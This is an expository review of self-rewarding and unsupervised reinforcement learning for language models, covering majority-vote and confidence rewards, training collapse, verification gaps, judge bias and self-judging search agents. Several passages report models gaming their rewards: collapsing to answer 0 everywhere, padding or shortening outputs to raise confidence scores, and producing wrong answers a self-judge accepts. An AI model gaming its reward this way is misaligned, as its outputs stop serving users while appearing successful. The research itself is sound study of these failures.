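Negative entropy and self-certainty both rise as the model's next-token distribution becomes more peaked. Negative entropy cannot exceed zero, while self-certainty keeps growing as unlikely tokens become less likely. Intuitor, a training method from 2025, uses self-certainty as its reward. Other methods use the probability of the whole output, or the average log-probability of its tokens. None of these formulas refers to the problem or to a correct answer, so whether they improve accuracy depends on whether the model's confident answers already tend to be correct before training.

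### Why agreement turns into certainty

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies the solution from which DPO is derived to voting. In that solution, an output's probability is proportional to p_ref × exp(reward / β). The reference here is the current policy, and β again sets how strongly moving away from it is penalized.

The majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0. A full step towards the solution therefore multiplies the probability of every output that ends in the majority answer by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone, and then rescales everything so that the total is 1. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, then:

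new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The odds, p / (1 − p), show the pattern more plainly:

new odds = e^(1/β) × old odds

Suppose β is 1, so each full step multiplies the odds by 2.72. Suppose also that the model initially answers 72 to the handshake problem with probability 0.40 and 36 with probability 0.25.

| Full steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 72 (majority, wrong) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
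| Probability of 36 (correct) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

If 36 had started at 0.40, it would have climbed to 0.93 in the same way, because the formula does not include correctness. This effect is called *sharpening*, because training concentrates probability on outputs the model already favoured. Solutions that share the majority answer keep the same probabilities relative to one another. In the limit, the policy is the starting policy with every solution that ends in another answer removed.

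He and colleagues prove that p converges to 1 under two assumptions:

- The majority answer never changes during training. This holds if the vote uses enough samples.
- Every update covers at least some minimum fraction of a full step.

If every update is a full step, the remaining probability, 1 − p, is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each time, which leaves about 37% of it when β is 1. Actual updates cover only part of a full step, so convergence is slower but reaches the same end point. The researchers checked this on four single problems with 1,024 samples each. The majority answers began with 7% to 15% of the probability, had at least 98.5% after 50 steps, and never lost their lead. Ordinary training uses far fewer samples (He and colleagues used eight), so the leading answer can change early on if the vote is close.

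*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated that rewarding answers by vote makes the model certain of its most likely answer, which causes reward hacking when that answer is wrong. Work by He and colleagues extends the analysis to confidence rewards. A separate convergence guarantee covers rewards based on log-probability.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small general-purpose model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards based on majority votes and once with rewards based on the true answers. At first, training with votes worked as well as training with the true answers, or better, on three sets of competition problems. As training went on, the majority-vote reward kept rising while the accuracy of both the rewards and the model fell.

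Poor settings did not cause the decline. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the strength of the penalty and the number of samples for five self-rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. When they combined the most stable settings, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the problems.

One experiment tested whether the early gains came from corrected mistakes by training the model on one problem at a time with a confidence reward. In 22 of 25 runs, training made the model more confident but did not change whether its top answer was correct. Two runs turned a wrong answer into a right one, and one did the opposite. In these three runs, the outcome depended on how often the highest-reward sample was correct during training. The answer in that sample can differ from the model's top answer at the start.

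Training on one problem could still improve another. He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of six problems whose highest-reward samples were mostly wrong, then tested it on two others. The model became more confident in its wrong answers to the training problems, but its answers to both test problems went from wrong to right. The test problems were favourable cases because they were the two that the model had got right after training on them directly.

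How a run fails depends on the reward formula. Voting and self-certainty cause a gradual decline, without a collapse during the first pass through the data. Rewarding the probability of the whole output makes outputs shorter, because every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If each token has probability 0.95, a 10-token output scores 0.60 and a 100-token output scores 0.006. Averaging the entropy or log-probability over all tokens removes this bias toward short outputs but leads to repetition. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a model can raise its average confidence by padding a solution with phrases it has already used.

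How long rewards based on votes stay accurate also depends on the starting model. The rewards for Llama-3.1-8B became almost entirely inaccurate by step 40, and those for the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A Qwen model of the same size that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training on true answers.

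### When every answer is zero

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe such a collapse in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with the majority-vote reward. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply after about 500 steps. By step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer regardless of the question. In a problem about how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, its working reached the correct mass of 68.4 grams, but its final answer was 0. In another, about a wheel driven by a constant torque, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed and again answered 0.

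All the sampled solutions agreed, so each earned the full reward of 1. This is reward hacking but not wireheading, because the program counted the votes correctly. In wireheading, an agent controls the measurement itself. The model also has difficulty escaping this state, because a group with equal rewards produces no update.

Rahman and colleagues compared votes and self-certainty as rewards across several models and subjects. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been trained on a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text, improved steadily when rewarded by votes. Self-certainty led to collapse in every case, whereas in He and colleagues' experiments it was one of the two slowest rewards to fail. He and colleagues had tuned the settings for each reward separately, which may explain part of the difference.

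Training on mathematics beforehand could make voting work for a weaker model. Rewards based on votes did not improve a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to follow instructions. They did improve the base version of the same model after Rahman and colleagues trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning. The same preparation did not have this effect when the reasoning was cut from the solutions. The researchers had kept only solutions with correct final answers, so the preparation required an answer key, although the self-reward stage did not.

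### Why many problems collapse together

The theorem from He and colleagues applies to each problem separately. It predicts that the model will become certain of some answer to the handshake problem and some answer to the sucrose problem, but not that both answers will be 0. It also doesn't explain another of their findings. When they trained for 600 steps on random subsets of the 17,000 problems, training was stable with 32 and 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. For each of the sizes 32, 128 and 512, the result was the same across three random seeds.

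Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains both facts by the parameters that problems share. In Ding's simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, plus and minus, and the log-odds of answering plus on problem i are:

z_i = u_i + λ × v

The parameter u_i is specific to that problem, v is shared by all problems, and λ sets how strongly v affects each one. In a language model, v could represent a preference for short answers, a certain format, or a particular number such as 0.

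When the vote uses three samples, the average push on z_i is proportional to p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of plus. The push is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. A problem with p = 0.60 gives a push of +0.048 and one with p = 0.40 gives −0.048, so the two cancel out in the shared parameter.

Now suppose that chance slightly raises the probability of plus on both problems, to 0.65 and 0.45. The pushes become +0.068 and −0.025. They no longer cancel, so v moves further towards plus and raises both probabilities again. If the probabilities had started at 0.90 and 0.10 and risen to 0.92 and 0.12, the pushes would have been +0.062 and −0.080, and v would have moved back. A problem amplifies a shared drift if its probability of plus is between about 0.21 and 0.79, and counteracts it outside that range.

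The outcome is a race. A problem's own parameter moves only when that problem comes up in training, while the shared parameter moves at every update. With more problems, each one takes longer to become decided, which gives the drift more time to grow. Collapse sets in above a critical number of problems:

critical number ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

Here δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the drift, and G is larger when the model's answers to the problems are less settled at the start. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter.

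Ding simulated this with a majority vote that was correct on 80% of the problems at the start. With λ = 0.1 and each problem's preferred answer starting at a probability of 0.62, the threshold was about 536 problems. With more problems than that, the majority-vote reward rose to 0.999 but accuracy fell to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer. Problems that started outside the undecided range never collapsed, even in much longer runs.

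Ding found more direct evidence that the shared direction causes the collapse, using a small neural network that classified whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding built one version in which no change to the parameters could push all the answers the same way, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, the collapse returned.

The theory is less useful for predicting when a given network will fail. Predictions based on measurements of the network before training were correct in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting a collapse. Ding also tried a bonus for a balanced overall mix of answers. The network stopped giving every input the same answer, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the link to the all-zero science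 answers is plausible but not established.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Shared parameters may also explain why voting works at first. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that a problem's own label barely affects what the model learns about that problem. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, the label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output, and the other problems in the batch accounted for the rest.

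Each training update is the sum of one vector per problem. A problem's vector is the same as the true answer would give if the vote is right, and contains an error if the vote is wrong. A hundred errors of length 1 add up to a length of 100 if they all point the same way, but only about 10 if their directions are unrelated. The useful parts of the vectors share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh unrelated errors however many votes are wrong.

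Wilson and colleagues tested this by scoring the same solutions from Qwen3-1.7B-Base in different ways. They estimated the cosine between the average update from each reward and the average update from true answers. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and a negative value means that training moves away from the correct update. (Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

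| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True rewards, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True rewards, some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True rewards, more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Intuitor | not applicable | 0.902 |

The length rule flipped the rewards of the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones. It did far more damage than random flips at the same error rate, because its errors all favoured shorter solutions. Intuitor favours confident solutions on every problem, which may be why its update deviates too. On two Llama models, the cosine for a length-corrected version of Intuitor was below 0.8. For voting, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five models tested.

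This helps explain why training improved the majority answers themselves in *TTRL*. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with votes for 20 steps and tested it on 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, which it had not trained on. The majority answer was wrong on 66 of them before training and became right on 13 of those, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would produce. Under He and colleagues' theorem, training on a single problem cannot correct that problem's majority answer, but what the model learns from other problems can correct it.

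True answers still worked better than votes, raising the accuracy of the majority answer on all 500 problems from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for votes. Doubling the number of problems per batch to 512 did not close an earlier gap. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive steps were slightly related and built up slightly faster than chance would predict, so updates that look almost identical one at a time can still lead to different models.

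Their runs were also far too short to reach the collapse that He and colleagues saw at around 1,000 steps. Voting is useful as long as its mistakes differ from problem to problem, but a model that answers 0 to everything makes the same mistake on all of them. A misconception that affects many problems could cause trouble much earlier, because the errors will not cancel if a model double-counts in every problem about pairs and not just in the one about handshakes.

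### Small training sets and outside checks

Since large training sets cause the collapse, one option is to train only on the few problems that need answers. He and colleagues did this with 40 competition problems. The majority-vote reward and accuracy both rose and then levelled off, and accuracy also improved on a separate competition. They suggest that a small set changes the model's responses to particular problems without shifting its general behaviour. After 600 steps, a model trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from its starting point, by their measure, as one trained on 512.

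They also chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct, yet the model still improved on two competitions. Training on this small set did not ruin the model, but the model grew more certain of its wrong answers to those 32 problems. The number of problems a model can train on without collapsing depends on the model, since Ding's network collapsed with fewer problems than He and colleagues' model did.

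*Co-rewarding* (2025) also collects votes on a rephrased version of each question. In its comparison, accuracy fell sharply with ordinary voting on all three Qwen models but stayed stable when votes on rephrased questions were added. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. Both methods can filter out answers that win by chance, but an error such as double-counting would probably persist when the question is reworded and could win by a wide margin.

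*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to add evidence from outside the vote, which can overturn a popular but false answer. For the handshake problem, a short program that lists all the pairs would be enough. He et al. tried a related idea on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They prompted the model to check its own expressions, which is much easier than finding them. The accuracy of these rewards dipped around step 200 as the model exploited errors in the checking, then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. This reward worked better than a confidence reward, but it again depends on a judge, and it needs a task in which checking is easy.

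### Voting on trajectories

Voting requires a program to extract an answer from each sample and check whether two answers match. He and colleagues note that this suits mathematics but that many general tasks have no suitable rule for comparing answers. Chen and colleagues used votes for arithmetic and algebra, but for programming they had the model write unit tests instead, because running a program against tests is easier than writing a correct program.

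A shopping trajectory ends in a short answer, the number of the product the agent bought. But in a store as large as WebShop, eight sensible purchases could easily be eight different products, and then no product would win the vote. Two sellers may also list the same shoe under different numbers. A developer could count purchases as equal if they match in type, colour and price range, but choosing those attributes is much the same work as writing WebShop's reward formula.

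Failed attempts may also match each other more often than successful ones. Two agents can fix the same bug by changing different lines, but agents that give up all leave the program unchanged. If three out of eight attempts do nothing and the other five each produce a different working repair, doing nothing wins the vote. Comparing individual actions is no easier, because the attempts soon reach different pages or files, where the same action means something else.

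For "a present my father would like", the vote would select the present that the agent buys most often. If that is the mug, training would make the agent more likely to buy it. Over thousands of customers, this preference could spread in the same way as the preference for 0, until the agent bought a mug for every such request.

Confidence rewards avoid the comparison problem because a program can compute them for any trajectory from the probabilities of the agent's own tokens. But they would measure how predictable the agent's actions are, not whether the purchase suits the customer. Failures like those seen in mathematics could occur here too. An agent could buy the first result to keep its trajectory short, or keep clicking between the same two pages because each click is easy to predict.

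A language model could read two trajectories and judge whether they achieved the same thing, but it could just as well judge whether either of them achieved what the customer asked for.

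## Whether a model judges better than it acts

Replacing the vote with a judge helps only if the judge can tell the model's good attempts from its bad ones. This is the second premise, and the generation-verification gap turns it into something researchers can measure. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap for any generator f and any judge g. They write J(f) for the average quality of f's outputs, which on mathematics problems is the share of correct answers. The judge scores each output, and a function w converts the score into a weight, such as 1 for outputs above a threshold and 0 for the rest. The weights give a new distribution over outputs:

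new probability of an output = f's probability × w(judge's score) / Z

gap(f, g) = J(f after weighting by g) − J(f)

Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In self-reward, f and g are the same model, so the gap is the improvement from discarding the outputs the model itself rejects, before any training.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 40% of attempts correctly. As a judge, it accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts:

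| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Accepted | 32 | 18 | 64% |
| Rejected | 8 | 42 | 16% |

The gap is 64 − 40 = 24 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the most that was possible. Here that is 24 / 60 = 0.4. The same result follows from the odds:

odds that an accepted answer is right = odds before judging × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

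Before judging, the odds that an answer is right are 40 to 60. The judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so multiplying the odds by 0.80 / 0.30 gives 16 to 9, which means 64% of accepted answers are right. The judge's effect on the odds depends only on the ratio of its two acceptance rates. A judge that accepts 8% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones would also raise the share of right answers from 40% to 64%, but it would leave far fewer answers to train on.

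If a model gives 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and the judge accepts half of each, it keeps 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The share of right answers is still 40%, so training on the accepted answers doesn't teach the model to be more accurate. A judge that favors persuasive mistakes does worse. If it accepts 30% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, only 20% of the accepted answers are right, and training on them makes the model less accurate.

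A positive gap produces a better model only if training closely reproduces the weighted distribution. A model can also improve for other reasons. In the first round of one experiment by Song and colleagues, two models improved by more than their gaps because training also taught them to write answers in the required format.

### Can a model learn from itself?

An obvious objection is that the judge and the policy share the same parameters, so a verdict contains no information that the model didn't already have. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) add in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

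A model can hold knowledge that rarely shows up in its answers. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist. During training, they tested whether each model could name the cure and whether it could tell if a proposed cure was right. All eight learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them, and at some points they recognised facts well above chance while producing almost none. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. A judge could make such knowledge usable by picking out the rare correct answers the model produces.

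Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When shown scores to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones. By the odds formula, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87% if it rejected its own wrong answers as reliably as it rejected the altered scores.

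That condition may well fail. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers to trivia questions, and the gap was below one percentage point at every size they tested, even for a model that got 41% of the questions right. They expected this, reasoning that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't. Another likely reason is that a model's own wrong answer already seems plausible to it, while a score altered by a researcher may not. The same caution applies to the agreement with human rankings that Yuan and colleagues reported, because their judge was not ranking the model's own answers in that test.

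The objection is stronger over repeated rounds. In the worked example, suppose the judge's errors are consistent, so that it always accepts the 18 persuasive wrong answers and always rejects the other 42. Once the model has learned to produce only the kinds of answer the judge accepts, it is right 64% of the time and its judge accepts everything it writes, so the gap is zero. If the judge's errors had been independent each time, accuracy would have risen to 83% in the second round and 93% in the third.

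Real models behave more like the consistent judge. Song and colleagues ran several rounds on school mathematics problems with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. The models' answers also became less varied. The chance that at least one of many attempts at a problem was correct went down, perhaps because the judge had been rejecting rare correct answers.

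### How large the gap is

Song and colleagues measured the gap by drawing 128 answers per problem from models that had only been pretrained and having each model judge each of its own answers once. On mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly every judging method they tried, although these models solved some of the problems. Medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before giving a verdict, but it was much smaller than the 24 points in the worked example. For a 72-billion-parameter model, three judging methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.65 points.

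The relative gap grew with pretraining compute, so larger models should gain more from judging themselves. When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the generator, because larger generators made mistakes that were harder to spot. Keeping the judge fixed therefore has another drawback, since the gap should shrink as the policy improves.

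Sudoku gave the most lopsided result. To check a completed four-by-four grid, a model only has to make sure that no number repeats in any row, column or block. A 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering by its own judgment added 17.0 percentage points, nearly tripling its accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering, because it couldn't carry out even this simple check.

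### A guarantee about certainty

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove a result that sounds much more optimistic, namely that repeated rounds of self-reward overcome a poor starting model. The reward in their proof is the model's own log-probability:

reward of an output = log p(output)

Putting this into the solution from which DPO is derived, with the current model as the reference, gives:

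new p = p^(1 + 1/β) / Z

If β is 1, each round squares every probability and rescales, which sharpens the distribution as voting does. A model that suggests the mug twice as often as the fishing reel will suggest it four times as often after one round and 16 times as often after two, regardless of which is the better present.

The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The set of models that training can reach includes the exact solution.
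- On every prompt and in every round, the model's likeliest output has a probability of at least c, which is above zero.
- The log-probability of that output exceeds the runner-up's by at least γ, also above zero.
- β is at most of the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs of outputs per round.

Fu and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if the final model gives its likeliest output a probability of 1 − δ or less, where δ is a tolerance that the analyst picks. After T rounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of failures is at most:

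1/(γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2) ]

Here κ is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its most likely output, so κ is large when those probabilities are low. Fu and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, the worst-case failure rate after a single round is at least on the order of √(κ/n), where n is the number of pairs per round. With more rounds, the term containing κ shrinks exponentially. The remaining term falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many pairs per round.

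Although the improvement is exponential, extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The definition of c covers the starting model as well as the later ones, so κ can never exceed 1/c, and the term that disappears is never larger than the term that stays. For long outputs, c is also very small, because an output's probability shrinks with every token.

The theorem does not consider whether answers are correct, so a model that becomes wrongly certain that nine people make 72 handshakes counts as a success. Fu and colleagues use log-probability as a stand-in for the model's assessment of quality, but a judge that reads an answer and writes a verdict can disagree with the probabilities. It can score the reel above the mug even though the model usually suggests the mug, and only such disagreements could correct the model. The theorem therefore gives little reason to trust or distrust the rubric-based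 judge in Yuan and colleagues' loop.

### Puzzles and integrals

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) tested a kind of judge that the theorem doesn't cover. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, the number puzzle that He and colleagues also used, with a copy of the same model marking each solution correct or incorrect. The judge saw only the final answer, so the policy couldn't influence the verdict with commentary. With three of the four judging prompts they tried, the policy found wrong answers that the judge accepted, which hurt the policy's true score. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the model improved by about 20%, as much as when a program checked its answers. The successful reward didn't use that program, but the researchers relied on it to see which judging prompts were failing.

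On a set of simple integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones. The model started at 54% accuracy, not counting formatting mistakes, so by the odds formula about 91% of the answers the judge accepted at first would have been right. Accuracy kept rising during training, even though the judge gradually accepted more wrong answers.

In a further experiment, the model also wrote its own practice integrals. It scored 43% on a 20-problem qualifying exam for a university integration contest, 8% better than before training. Simonds and colleagues point out that this is above GPT-4o's 42%, but a one-point difference on 20 problems means very little.

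In their most interesting result, the judge was worse at the task than the model it judged. GPT-4o scored 42%, while the version of Qwen it judged started at 50% and rose to 67%. GPT-4o must have been better at recognising correct integrals than at finding them, because otherwise its verdicts could hardly have taken Qwen so far past GPT-4o's own score.

In all the experiments where Qwen judged itself, the judge was a frozen copy from before training. The experiments are therefore a good test of whether a model can judge its own kind of work, but a weaker test of the full loop, in which the judge changes too. Simonds and colleagues suspect that the frozen judge caused the plateau in the contest experiment.

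### Acting and judging in games

For an agent, the premise applies to actions as well as answers. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a language model in web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and simulated robot control. In the first, GPT-4o chose every action. In the second, a smaller model (Llama 3 for text, PaliGemma for images) picked, from pairs of observations, the one that showed more progress towards the goal. The researchers fitted a reward model to these preferences, with the formula Christiano and colleagues had used for video clips, and trained a separate agent on it.

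The agents trained on preferences did well in all four domains, about as well as agents trained on hand-designed rewards. GPT-4o matched them only on the web tasks. In a small grid world with a key and a locked door, the learned reward rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door, so the agent learned much faster than from a single reward at the goal.

Klissarov and colleagues looked for the reason by asking a model which of two actions had led from one observation to the next, and which of two observations would follow an action. It did relatively poorly on both. A model can apparently recognise progress without knowing which action will produce it, although the researchers note that this doesn't explain the Wordle result.

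The comparison favours judging in one respect, because the preference-trained agents practised in the environment and GPT-4o didn't. The researchers also fine-tuned a language model to act, with a similar amount of computation and experience, and found the reward approach much more efficient. But these results don't measure the gap as Song and colleagues define it, because no model judged its own attempts. On the web tasks, which are the closest to shopping, the reward approach had no advantage over letting GPT-4o act.

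The judging also had limits. On one robot task, agents trained on PaliGemma's preferences succeeded only 15% of the time. The agents did much better after the researchers trained PaliGemma on about 100 images from the task, captioned by GPT-4o.

### Favouring one's own answers

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines *self-preference bias* as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. This bias is easy to mistake for good judgment, because a strong model is usually right to prefer its own answers to a weak model's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early measurements for ignoring this. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for quality by subtracting a trusted "gold" judgment of each answer from the score the model gives itself.

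The bias also varies widely between models. On a standard set of prompts, *UDA* (2025) compared the scores that models gave their own answers with the scores other judges gave the same answers. The differences ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models under-rated themselves.

In the basic self-reward loop, the judge compares only the model's own answers with one another, so self-preference does harm only if the judge overrates some of them more than others. *UDA* suggests that judges may favour familiar styles of writing because they assign those styles higher probability. Such a judge would prefer the answers most typical of the model, and its verdicts would begin to resemble a confidence reward.

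A judge that answers only yes or no can also be so lenient that it accepts wrong answers almost as often as right ones. If the judge in the worked example accepted 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, the gap would fall from 24 points to 4. Song and colleagues found that when models scored their own answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common score was 10.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* also notes a repeated finding that a judge's accuracy on a task rises with its accuracy at doing the task. A model is therefore likely to judge its own work least accurately on the tasks where it most needs to improve.

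### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models' judgment where no program can check the answer. They asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time.

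The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. The other models, including several of the strongest as of August 2026, scored within the range expected from guessing. One of them was Opus 4.6, which had written the proposals, so it showed no clear ability to tell which of its own proposals experts would prefer. Reversing the order of the two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points.

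Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt. Those pairs are the closest to self-reward, which always compares answers to one prompt. But 18 pairs is a very small sample, and part of the failure came from the test's instructions. The researchers had been told to disregard how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models gave that too much weight even though they saw the same instructions. Hiding the prompt raised accuracy on the same-prompt pairs by 17 points.

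The labels record researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had used little text and no web search. More time might improve both the researchers' judgments and the model's. But before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so for many proposals there may be no stable preference for a model to learn.

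### Which tasks have shown a gap

Davidson and colleagues sort generation-verification gaps into factual, computational and aesthetic ones. The evidence for self-reward is strongest for computational tasks, where a sufficiently capable model can check an answer by, for example, recalculating a sum or differentiating a proposed integral. For facts, models can recognise answers they don't produce, but Song and colleagues found almost no gap when models judged their own trivia answers. For matters of taste, Davidson and colleagues point to earlier work in which models preferred stronger models' outputs to their own but couldn't match them. That shows some ability to recognise quality, but not that a model can rank several attempts of its own.

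The shopping agent's two requests illustrate the two cases. For the black-and-blue sneakers under 90 dollars, the judge can check the colour, price and sole on the product page against the request, which is quick even if the search was long. For "a present my father would like", the judge would have to choose between the mug and the reel using the same general ideas about fathers that led the agent to the mug.

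## Self-reward for agents that act over many steps

The third premise is that self-reward works for whole trajectories as well as for single results, such as a pair of sneakers checked against a request.

Tools can help the judge as well as the agent. Without them, a judge has only the text of an answer and what it learned in training. If the agent is shopping for shoes, a judge with access to the store can reopen the product page and look at the soles. But a trajectory is much longer than a written answer, and judging its outcome doesn't show which steps deserve credit. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) sorts training methods by the unit that receives credit: a token, a passage such as one reasoning step, a full turn with its tool call, or one agent's contribution to a group.

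Agents that operate computers or robots often learn from the judgments of a separate vision-language model, but several groups have trained search and tool-use agents on the agents' own judgments.

### One model in three roles

*Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a search agent trained without human-written questions or answers. In the method, Agentic Self-Learning, a single model (Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct) writes questions, answers them and judges the answers. The three roles share weights, so training one changes the others. Each role can search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which returns three passages per query.

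Each cycle has three phases:

1. The question setter searches for material and writes questions with reference answers. The judge assesses each pair several times, and the loop drops pairs whose average score is too low. The solver then attempts each remaining question several times, and the judge marks every attempt 1 or 0. The setter's reward depends on how varied these marks are.
2. The judge marks attempts from the first phase again. It earns 1 when its new mark matches the reference label for that attempt, and 0 otherwise.
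3. The solver attempts the questions again, and the judge's mark is its reward. If more than half of the attempts at a question pass, the setter has to write a harder version in the next cycle. Otherwise it has to write an easier one.

The setter's reward is the entropy of the marks. If p is the share of attempts that the judge marks correct, then, measured in bits:

reward = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

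With eight attempts per question, the rewards would be:

| Attempts marked correct | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter's reward | 0 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |

The setter gets no reward for a question that the solver always or never gets right, so it learns to write questions of medium difficulty, as the problem-writer did in Chen and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. Such questions also suit group-relative training, which produces no update when every answer to a question gets the same reward.

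The judge's reference labels are the marks it gave in the first phase. Sun and colleagues say the judge's reward is based on rule-based verification, but they name no other source of labels in their procedure. The judge's prompt contains the question and the solver's answer, but not the setter's reference answer.

Suppose the judge marks a certain kind of answer correct 70% of the time. A new mark of "correct" will match the stored label 70% of the time and "wrong" only 30%, so training pushes the judge towards marking all such answers correct. This is sharpening again, applied to verdicts instead of answers, and it makes the judge more consistent whether or not its usual verdict is right.

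The judge can look facts up, so some outside evidence enters the loop. In one example, an answer said that a sitcom character's nickname for a newsreader came from a Popeye comic strip. The judge searched Wikipedia, confirmed the nickname, found nothing about the comic strip and marked the answer wrong. Because the solver and judge share weights, anything the model learns about searching as a solver can also help it search as a judge.

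### Comparisons with rule-based rewards

Before building the full loop, Sun and colleagues compared three rewards for a search agent. The first was a rule that checked for a word-for-word match with a known answer. The second was a verdict from a fixed copy of the starting model. The third was a verdict from a judge that shared the policy's weights, so it changed as the policy trained. Both judges produced better agents than the rule. The shared-weight judge produced the best agent, and that agent's accuracy was still rising when training ended.

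These results appear as graphs rather than numbers. The rule used for comparison was also crude because, like WebShop's original formula, it gave no credit for different wording. Outperforming such a brittle formula is weaker evidence for the judge than outperforming a reliable check would be.

A second preliminary experiment increased the number of generated questions from 1,000 to 10,000 and then to 46,000. Accuracy rose with each increase, so the model's own questions were useful practice material.

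Sun and colleagues mainly compared Agentic Self-Learning with Search-R1, a search agent that learns from real questions and a rule-based reward. Search-R1 did best early in training but soon levelled off and then declined. Agentic Self-Learning improved from cycle to cycle and eventually overtook it without any human-labelled data, though part of its final lead reflects Search-R1's decline. Sun and colleagues also adapted Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two earlier methods in which a model sets its own tasks, to search. Both improved for two cycles and then stalled.

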